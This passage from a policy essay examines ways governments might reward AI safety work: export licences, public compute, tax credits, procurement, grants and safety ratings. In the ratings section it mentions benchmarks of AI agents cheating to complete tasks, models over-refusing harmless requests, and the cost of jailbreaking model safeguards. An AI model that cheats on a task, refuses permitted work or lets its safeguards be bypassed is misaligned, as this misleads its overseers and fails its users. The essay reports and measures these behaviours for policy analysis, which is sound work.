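A European certification scheme could check the tiers. CFG also suggests that an application should succeed automatically if the authorities miss their deadline. This would protect builders from slow officials, but it would be a bad rule for a safety condition, because an overworked verifier would approve applications it hadn't finished checking.

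Both versions of the zones mainly address theft, so a company could qualify without doing any alignment work, and the zone would help it train a much larger model. An evaluation agreement like the one in Order 14141 would at least give outsiders a chance to notice if that model misled its users.

### Chip export licences

American export rules cover advanced AI chips made anywhere with American technology, so the US government can set conditions for foreign buyers as well as for domestic builders. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, created a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance so that they could get chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host country would have to promise to keep the technology safe.

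The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) expanded this programme into a worldwide quota system. The table combines the rule's terms with estimates of how many advanced chips the quotas equal, taken from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Buyer | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in one of 18 close allies, buying for use there | No cap | A promise not to pass the chips on without permission |
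| "Universal" trusted buyer, based in the US or a close ally | Freedom to place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one other country, and 25% in all of them together | Trusted-buyer standards |
| "National" trusted buyer, based anywhere except a country of concern | Up to 320,000 chips over two years in the approved country | Trusted-buyer standards, and possibly extra terms for that country |
| Other buyer outside the close allies | A share of a national cap of 50,000 chips | A licence for larger orders |

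Trusted status was a valuable reward for a cloud company outside the allied countries. A company with that status could buy 320,000 chips, while all the companies without it shared a national cap of 50,000. That cap could double if the country's government signed an agreement with the US government on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

To become a trusted buyer, a company needed a good record or a credible plan on physical, cyber and staff security, on obeying export law and on respecting human rights. It could not have the foreign military or intelligence ties that the rule prohibited, and it had to stop relying on advanced chips and network equipment from China and other embargoed countries. It also needed permission to train the most powerful closed models outside the allied group. So that the Bureau could verify compliance, companies certified that they would follow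 the standards, reported their chip stocks twice a year and had to let officials inspect their records on site.

These standards concern whether the buyer is trustworthy, whom it is connected to, where the chips are and how they are protected. Respect for human rights comes closest to a condition on the harm that AI might do, but a company can respect human rights and still fail to make its models do what it intends. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as giving access to buyers that accept "safety and security mitigations". The rule's main purpose was to keep chips and models away from America's adversaries, though a reader could easily take that phrase to mean that it rewarded AI safety in general.

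The rule's reward was never tested. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Bureau announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The guide covers a later rule, which formally rescinded the first in November 2026.

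Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security had made it easier to sell some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. The recipient must secure its premises and screen the people who use the chips remotely.

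An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. It must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, so the government does not have to take the seller's word. A reward for AI safety would need an equally independent verifier. But this laboratory checks only the chips' specifications, such as processing power and memory, and the conditions do not require testing the models the buyer trains on them.

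These licences covered physical chips, so Chinese developers could still rent similar ones in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

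The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing capacity. This is equivalent to about 760 advanced chips, based on the diffusion rule's limit for small orders, which was 26.9 million units or about 1,700 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau counts the combined capacity of sites that share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

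The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence requirements depend on where a company is based and where its chips might end up. Remote access by a Chinese laboratory can therefore require a licence when access by an American one does not, whatever alignment research either has done.

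The rule is still relevant to alignment schemes, because a reward of compute offers little incentive if a company that fails the condition can rent the same chips elsewhere. To prevent this, someone has to trace who owns each customer and how data centres are connected. A government would need much the same information to withhold compute from a careless developer.

### Public computers

A government that funds a computer can decide who uses it and for what, so it could attach a safety condition to access without passing a law that binds the whole industry. Existing programmes mostly serve researchers and small companies that cannot afford their own large clusters.

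The US National Science Foundation launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It offers time on government supercomputers and on services that technology companies contribute. The first call for research projects focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing models, understanding how they work internally and making them follow safety guarantees. Later calls opened the pilot to many other subjects. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre for a permanent version.

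That first call came closer to rewarding alignment than any of the chip licences, because applicants had to propose research on safe AI. However, the call didn't require them to adopt a safety practice in the rest of their work.

Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If the legislature provides the money, the law requires a consortium to design the cluster, recommend how to choose users and projects, and report by 1 January 2027. The stated aims include safe and ethical AI. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it doesn't link this requirement to CalCompute.

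The European Union's AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical help for start-ups, small companies and researchers. EuroHPC, the body that coordinates Europe's public supercomputers, had chosen 19 by October 2025. Eligible small companies can use the machines for free for innovation projects. Applicants must be based in a participating country, and the largest allocations also depend on a review of the project's quality and feasibility. The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable models, but these apply whether or not a developer uses a public supercomputer.

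Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. British researchers and smaller companies respond to calls for applications, which are judged on the proposed project. The government promised its own AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the compute. Priority access gives safety researchers more compute, but it doesn't give other users a reason to change what they do.

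The American, European and British programmes require lawful and responsible use, but they do not generally require a safety framework or outside tests of the finished model. This is reasonable for most users, since a university team running a small experiment poses little danger and extra paperwork could discourage useful work. A government could require safety frameworks and outside tests only for the few allocations large enough to train a very capable model.

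### Which companies would respond?

Public computers are too small to influence the companies that train the most advanced models. Isambard-AI has 5,448 advanced chips. At IFP's price of $45,000 per chip, a comparable private cluster would cost about $245 million, or 0.3% of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to invest in AI data centres in 2025.

Faster access to power is worth more to such a company, but its value depends on what the company could get without the condition. Suppose a federal site lets a company start using 100,000 chips six months earlier than a private one would. At $11,250 per chip per year, the earlier start is worth about $560 million. If the government also offers an unconditional fast track that saves five of those six months, the conditional offer saves only one more month, worth about $94 million. In this way, the July 2025 order weakened the case for accepting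 conditions, and other countries can do the same. IFP describes Gulf states that offer AI companies cheap energy and money from their sovereign wealth funds.

These figures count only the cost of idle hardware. A company that expects to gain enormously from being first would put a higher value on saving six months, so it might accept stricter conditions in exchange for speed. But it would also gain the most from using the new data centre to make its AI more capable.

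Export licences can put more pressure on a foreign company that has no equally good source of chips. They have much less influence on the most capable American developers, which don't need one to buy chips for use at home. To influence those companies through the compute they already have, a government would need a different tool, such as a rule requiring them to devote a minimum share of it to safety.

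Start-ups and academics have the fewest other ways to get compute, and a modest grant of free computing time can determine whether a project happens. They might accept demanding conditions, but few of them train the most concerning models. For these users, a condition on the research topic, like the one in the first American call, or compute credits for alignment researchers may do more good than requiring them to adopt a large developer's safety practices.

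## Can tax credits, public purchasing and grants buy more safety work?

Money can influence developers that don't need a public computer or an export licence. Any company that pays tax can claim a tax credit, and a government that buys AI services can favour careful suppliers. Grants pay for research outside the companies. In each case officials have to decide what counts as safety work, though the people asking for the money usually know more about it.

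### Two plans for a tax credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a tax credit worth 25% of what they spend on "AI security research and responsible development". To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. The group wanted Republicans to include it in that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but Congress passed the bill without it.

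Alignment is only one of the eight kinds of research that qualify under the plan. The others include data privacy, bias, protection against unauthorised access, and how people work with AI. A company could therefore earn the credit by expanding its privacy research without doing any more work on alignment. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the plan and adds a stricter requirement for the safety framework, which would have to state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. But the company would write the framework itself, and the credit would not depend on how safe its models are.

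In *Racing to Safety* (2026), law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the plan, the research credit would cover spending such as alignment research, staff training and tests against deliberate attacks. Customers would get their credit for buying products that meet published standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a subsidised company's system later caused a serious safety failure, the government would take back the credit. It could also impose rising tax surcharges on companies that fell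 short of safety standards.

Recovering the credit after a serious failure would tie the reward to a result, but only weakly. A company that had claimed $35 million and saw a 1% chance of such a failure would expect to lose $350,000. After a catastrophe, it might be unable to repay the credit. A surcharge could be much larger, but companies could not decline it, so it would lack the political advantage that Arbel claims for rewards.

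Under the proposal in Arbel's earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the IRS would check claims by drawing on its experience judging ordinary research credits. Companies would have to keep detailed records of their safety work, and officials would use industry benchmarks as they emerged. Records can show that an engineer spent March on a project, but an IRS auditor would still have to decide whether the project was safety work, and Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise. Benchmarks are an uncertain guide too, because scores on many of them rise as models become more capable.

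A narrower idea is to reward security instead of alignment. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) asks forecasters whether the U.S. or UK will offer tax incentives before 2029 to companies whose models pass an independent security audit.

### What the credit would pay

Haykel illustrates the first plan with an invented company that has $40 million of qualifying spending and receives a 25% benefit, or $10 million. Haykel calls this a credit, which would normally cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, but also describes it as tax-free income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, not taxing $10 million of income would save the company only $2.1 million.

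It is also unclear whether the 25% applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase over the previous year. Haykel's formula applies it to all of it, and treats the increase as a condition that the company must meet first. For a company that raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, the possible readings give very different answers:

| The 25% applies to | Value as a credit against tax | Value as tax-free income |
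|---|---|---|
| All $140 million | $35 million | $7.35 million |
| The $40 million increase | $10 million | $2.1 million |

If the formula works as published and the benefit is a true credit, the company receives $35 million. It has spent an extra $40 million, so the additional safety work costs it a net $5 million.

Now suppose another company leaves its safety work unchanged at $100 million but reclassifies $40 million of its existing capability research as safety research. It also reports $140 million and receives $35 million, at almost no cost. It meets the condition that spending must rise, because its reported spending has risen. The requirement to publish gives some protection, since a company would not want to reveal its most valuable capability research for a tax credit. But it could reclassify work it was willing to publish, or ask to redact the parts it wasn't.

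The company could collect even more by reclassifying the work gradually. If it reclassified another $4 million each year for the ten years of the credit, its reported spending would rise steadily from $104 million to $140 million. It would collect $305 million in total without doing any additional safety work.

Paying only for each year's increase would cut that to $10 million, but it would also remove most of the incentive for honest companies. A company that permanently raised its real spending by $40 million would spend an extra $400 million over the decade and receive $10 million, all in the first year. A better compromise would be a fixed baseline, with the increase always measured from the original $100 million, so that the honest company received $10 million every year. A company that relabelled $40 million in the first year would receive the same, so someone would still have to be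 able to tell real increases from relabelled spending.

Last year's spending is also an easy baseline to exceed in a fast-growing industry. If a company's research budget doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion while its safety spending rose from $100 million to $140 million, safety would fall from 10% of the budget to 7%. The company would still earn the full credit, perhaps for an increase it had already planned.

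### Would companies bother to relabel?

Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, but doubts that companies would exploit this to spend safety subsidies on capability. Arbel argues that they already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations.

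A tax credit probably wouldn't pay for much more capability research, because developers with billions to spend do not need $35 million from the IRS to train a model. But companies would still have a reason to relabel other work as safety research, even if they had no specific plans for the money, and they could do so just by reading the definition of safety research broadly.

A company that plainly lies about its safety spending risks its reputation, but much of the work is hard to classify as either safety research or product development. For example, tools for seeing how a model works internally can help researchers look for deception and help engineers fix a product. A company could count the whole cost of these tools as safety research and defend the claim in public.

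Arbel also expects the credit to influence how a research director assigns engineers and chips. A credit large enough to do that is also large enough to influence how an accountant classifies their work, which is much easier to change than the assignments themselves.

Audits could deter relabelling, but the penalty would have to be severe if auditors rarely caught false claims. Suppose they detect one false claim in ten and recover the $35 million each time. A company that cares only about money would still expect to gain from relabelling unless it also faced a fine of at least $315 million. If auditors caught half of all false claims, a fine of $35 million would be enough.

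### Is a credit too small to matter?

A credit of $35 million is tiny compared with what a leading developer hopes to earn from a more capable model. Arbel replies that the credit only has to influence where a company spends its next dollar, so its total budget is the wrong comparison. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1–2%. The company had the resources but chose to use them elsewhere.

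The argument is correct, but only for a limited range of projects. A 25% credit reduces the cost of a dollar of safety research to 75 cents, so a company will switch a dollar from capability to safety only if it already values the safety work at between 75% and 100% of the alternative. If it values the safety work at half as much, the credit makes no difference. Nobody knows how many projects fall within that range, but there are likely to be fewer in a fierce race. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a discount on safety work had to be about 42% to make them careful.

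A deduction would be weaker still. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting a company deduct an extra 50% of the cost of its safety work from its taxable income. At a tax rate of 21%, that would save the company 10.5 cents in tax for each dollar it spends on safety work.

Companies that make a loss pay no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would give them nothing until they became profitable. Haykel suggests paying such companies in cash or letting them sell their credits. This affects how much extra safety work the credit buys, because a young company that is short of money may postpone work that a rich one would do anyway.

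The proposed credit for customers could be much larger. In Arbel's example, the government gives a business back 10% of what it spends on a certified AI service. If a developer sold $20 billion of certified services a year to eligible customers, the credit would be worth $2 billion to them, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep its certificate. Foreign developers would have the same reason, as foreign appliance makers did when American tax credits favoured efficient products. But the government would pay mostly for purchases that customers would have made anyway, and if the certificate's standards were weak, it would spend billions for little extra safety work.

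### Lessons from drugs for rare diseases

Both Arbel's essay and the 2025 draft take the Orphan Drug Act as a model. This 1983 US law gave drug companies a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for rare-disease drugs, which otherwise had too few customers to be profitable. It is one of the better tests of whether a tax credit can redirect rich companies' research.

In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, Yin (2006) compared trials before and after the law for diseases that qualified and for uncommon diseases that did not. The law raised the annual number of new trials by an average of 68% for rare diseases that doctors had long recognised. The increase was brief for the rarest of these diseases, and Yin thinks companies were probably finishing drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. It lasted longer for diseases with more patients, where the credit was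 more likely to make continuing research worthwhile.

A 68% increase is large, but most of the subsidised trials would still have happened anyway. The law added 68 trials for every 100 that would have taken place without it. If each trial cost the same and every company claimed the credit, the government paid half the cost of 168 trials to get 68 more. That is about $1.24 for each extra dollar of trials, much more than the 50 cents that the rate of the credit might suggest. It may be well worth paying that for a new treatment, and it may be worth paying for a new alignment method too.

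Drug companies also relabelled. The law set the limit for a rare disease at 200,000 American patients, so a company could qualify by dividing a commoner disease into smaller ones and testing its drug on one of them. Some divisions were medically sensible, because patients with the same disease can need different drugs. Yin therefore looked for signs that companies were dividing diseases to get the credit, and found several:

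- Companies seldom divided diseases that already qualified, but often divided diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients.
- Doctors prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the approved number of patients would suggest.
- The drugs were less likely to be new molecules or to receive the priority review that regulators give to promising treatments.

Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials attributed to the law came from this artificial division. At least 10% were trials that companies would have run anyway and had relabelled, and the remaining 15% were minor innovations that did not deserve the subsidy. These companies were already wealthy and had reputations to protect, so the finding is hard to reconcile with Arbel's view that firms would not bother. But three-quarters of the additional trials were not artificial, so relabelling wasted some of the money but did not defeat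 the law's purpose.

Before Congress set the 200,000-patient limit, a company had to prove that a drug would be unprofitable. That test was closer to what Congress wanted to know, but it was so difficult and expensive to meet that hardly any companies responded. In 1984 Congress replaced it with the patient count, which companies could meet easily and also exploit. Anyone designing a credit for AI safety would face the same choice between a condition that discourages honest applicants and one that admits dishonest ones.

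Other evidence on the drug credit is less clear. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (Yang, 2022), a master's thesis, found a tentative association between the 2017 cut in the credit from 50% to 25% and fewer drugs in development. A study reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, attributes the later boom in rare-disease drugs largely to high prices and a lack of generic competitors. In 2014 such drugs had an average list price of $118,820 per patient per year, compared with $23,331 for other drugs. The credit worked alongside the prospect of a very profitable product, which much alignment research does not offer.

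Relabelling would probably be easier in AI. Drug regulators could at least confirm that a trial had taken place and roughly how many people had the disease, but tax officials have no similar way to check alignment research. Yin suggested making companies repay some of the credit if a drug's sales outside its approved use passed a set level. Governments might similarly recover the credit if an AI company later used the subsidised research mainly to improve its products, but this would also penalise safety methods that happen to be commercially useful.

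### Buying from safer suppliers

Governments can also favour suppliers that hold a safety certificate when they buy AI services. Under a price preference, for example, an agency might treat a certified bid as 10% lower than it is. A certified bid of $108 million would then beat an uncertified one of $100 million, and the agency would pay $8 million extra for whatever the certificate guaranteed. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter", which would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research.

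AI companies already need certification to sell to the American government, but it mostly covers security. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its Claude models also qualified for the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

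The dispute that followed shows how a large customer can press a developer to relax its own limits. Anthropic's terms for the department banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

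In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. The company had until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions or label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

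Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

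The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no sound basis for calling it a saboteur. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a label that the department had imposed under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision and one judge dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to do so.

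Besides disliking criticism, the department had an argument about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. An elected government also has a stronger claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. However, the district court found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through its technology or see how the department used the model.

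Nobody disputed that the department is free to choose its suppliers, and the district court accepted this. That freedom matters more for reward schemes than the legal question does. It means a buyer can favour companies that set fewer limits on use, without punishing anyone, by writing "any lawful use" into its contracts. If a safety certificate required developers to prohibit some lawful military uses, a company could not both hold the certificate and accept the department's standard terms.

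Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing can affect even leading AI companies. It clearly can, but a programme that rewards safety under one administration could reward the opposite under the next. The dispute also shows a limit to purchasing, since Anthropic gave up the business and kept its two restrictions. A company that valued a safety certificate as little as Anthropic valued keeping this customer would be equally hard to influence.

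### Grants for alignment research

Grants can be more precise than credits or contracts because the funder reads a proposal for each project. The largest recent example is Britain's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 of them. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, which averages £450,000 per project. At $1.30 to the pound, the fund was worth about $35 million, the same as the tax credit for one company in the example above.

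Grants from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment programme ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to *The Alignment Project*, the programme can also offer researchers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, advice from the institute's alignment team and introductions to private investors. The compute could matter as much as the cash, since few university departments can afford large experiments.

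The condition for this funding is much closer to alignment than the conditions in the tax plans. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for work on either preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, or designing systems that do not try to take them. Staff judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then made the final assessment.

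None of the five criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant. The UK AI Security Institute does ask this for a separate Challenge Fund, which its *Grants* page describes as seeking research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The fund normally pays each month, after researchers report on agreed milestones. Applicants can easily claim that a project depends on the money, but the question at least gives reviewers a reason to reject work that a company would pay for.

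Companies are most likely to neglect research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves. If one developer publishes a better way to detect deception, its rivals can use it for free. Companies also have little reason to fund theory that may take a decade to become useful, or attempts to show that their own preferred method will fail. The Alignment Project supports some work of this kind, including research by economists at Yale and MIT on how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit organisation, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

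A project by the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli is harder to classify. They are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which might help developers steer models away from harmful behaviour. They will also test whether a related change can speed up training and improve performance. The institute described both aims openly. But any AI company would like faster training, so this part of the project is less likely to need public money. It could also help developers build more powerful systems sooner.

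Less candid applicants could describe only the safety benefit. Reviewers could make this harder by asking how much the project would help a developer that cared nothing about safety. If it would help a great deal, the funder could pay for only the safety experiments, or ask a company to pay for the rest. The funder should not reject every such project, because developers are more likely to adopt an alignment method that also improves their products.

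In February 2026 the government promised that a second round would open that summer. The institute later announced that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A gap like this can undo some of the first round's benefits, because research groups find it hard to keep staff between grants, and a mathematician considering a move into alignment will want to know that there will still be funding in three years.

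### When AI companies fund outside research

Some of the money for the Alignment Project comes from the companies whose systems the research is meant to make safer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" and that the grant complements the company's own alignment work.

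A donation to a shared fund protects researchers' independence better than a direct grant, because a public body runs the competition and the donor does not choose the winners. Companies can still influence research without interfering in any single decision. A scientist who hopes for another grant, or who needs a company's credits to run experiments, may avoid a project likely to embarrass that company. The institute may also hesitate to offend a donor that provides a fifth of its fund. There is no evidence that either has happened here, but self-censorship would be hard to detect.

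The project's advisory board raises a similar question. One member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant, and another works at Google DeepMind. Alignment is a small field, and a board without such connections would probably know less about it. A funder can reduce the risk by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules and naming who took part in each decision. It can also ask companies to commit their money several years ahead, so they cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

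## Does public standing push companies towards safety?

Rewarding a company with a good reputation requires no chips or tax revenue. Several organisations now rate AI developers on safety, and the stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". But a grade puts pressure on a company only if someone the company depends on acts on it.

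### Who would act on a grade?

Recruits might push companies towards safety, because the best researchers can choose between employers. A company they regard as careless might have to pay more or hire weaker candidates. Arbel expects companies to use prestige from safety work to attract talent, since they already advertise their positions on capability leaderboards. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing evidently care how carefully their industry moves, but they signed it while working for the companies that worried them, so concern about safety does not always make people leave. Better evidence would be a change in applications or resignations after a new grade, but this is hard to find.

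Business customers have a reason to avoid a supplier whose model might embarrass them. Anthropic has led every edition of the index, and in July 2026 its revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But Anthropic's rate had risen 38% from $47 billion in May, while its safety score had barely changed in a year, so an improved grade cannot explain the growth. A lasting reputation for care may have contributed, as may a more capable model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, which gives buyers a good reason not to rely on them.

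Investors should care about safety if an accident would reduce the value of their shares, but those who expect one company to win most of the market may prefer speed. There is little evidence that safety grades affect what AI companies pay for capital.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that governments could make a minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public contracts. This could tie a company's revenue to its reputation for safety. So far, a good grade has offered little protection from an unfriendly government. Anthropic came first in the December 2025 index, but the Department of Defense labelled it a supply chain risk less than three months later.

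### What the ratings measure

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Most of the evidence was public, such as safety frameworks, research papers and news reports. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its domain scores.

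| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
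| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, the domain closest to alignment, covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or surpass people. No company scored above a D+ in this domain.

The index mainly grades documents and disclosure. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores from standard tests of how models behave, and all four are in the current harms domain. If the experts gave that domain's nine indicators equal weight, the tests would determine about 7% of a company's overall score. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company that does poor safety work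 from one that does good work but says little about it.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit with its own political aims. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades across the industry support its case. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI received an F, was an early donor.

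The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, so a company that fully disclosed bad practices could score well. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The latest average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline from the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, including xAI, which scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that researcher Kevin Klyman took a job at Google that October, after the team had finalised the scores.

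FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. The testers found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. The cost was under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI calls this "security", but the estimate covers misuse by customers, not theft of the model. The launch announcement describes FAR.AI as independent but does not name its funders.

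Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another behavioural rating on 1 December. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The tests cover only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leave deception for later versions. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop a list of risks to accompany the rating, and says that industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Companies that sell models therefore had some influence on what the rating covers.

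A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still deceive the person using it. The public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, includes a test closer to alignment, which measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8% in November 2026.

### Where the ratings disagree

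The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI rank the four developers they both cover in much the same order, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and xAI last. But they differ on how far apart the developers are. In the institute's index, Google is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. On FAR.AI's measure, Google's model costs at most about five times as much to break as xAI's, while OpenAI's costs at least 47 times as much as Google's. A customer would therefore put Google among the leaders based on the institute's index, but near the bottom based on FAR.AI's measure.

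Some companies that fail one rating do well in another. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades models on four dimensions drawn partly from European law. It gives a B to both DeepSeek V3.2, which scores 73 out of 100, and xAI's Grok 4.20, which scores 71. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores 73.

Alibaba is a clearer case, because the conflicting result comes from one of the institute's own sources. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from AIR-Bench, a Stanford test of whether models behave in line with government rules and company policies. The table compares these scores with the overall scores in that edition.

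| Company | Behaviour test (out of 1) | Place | Overall index score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
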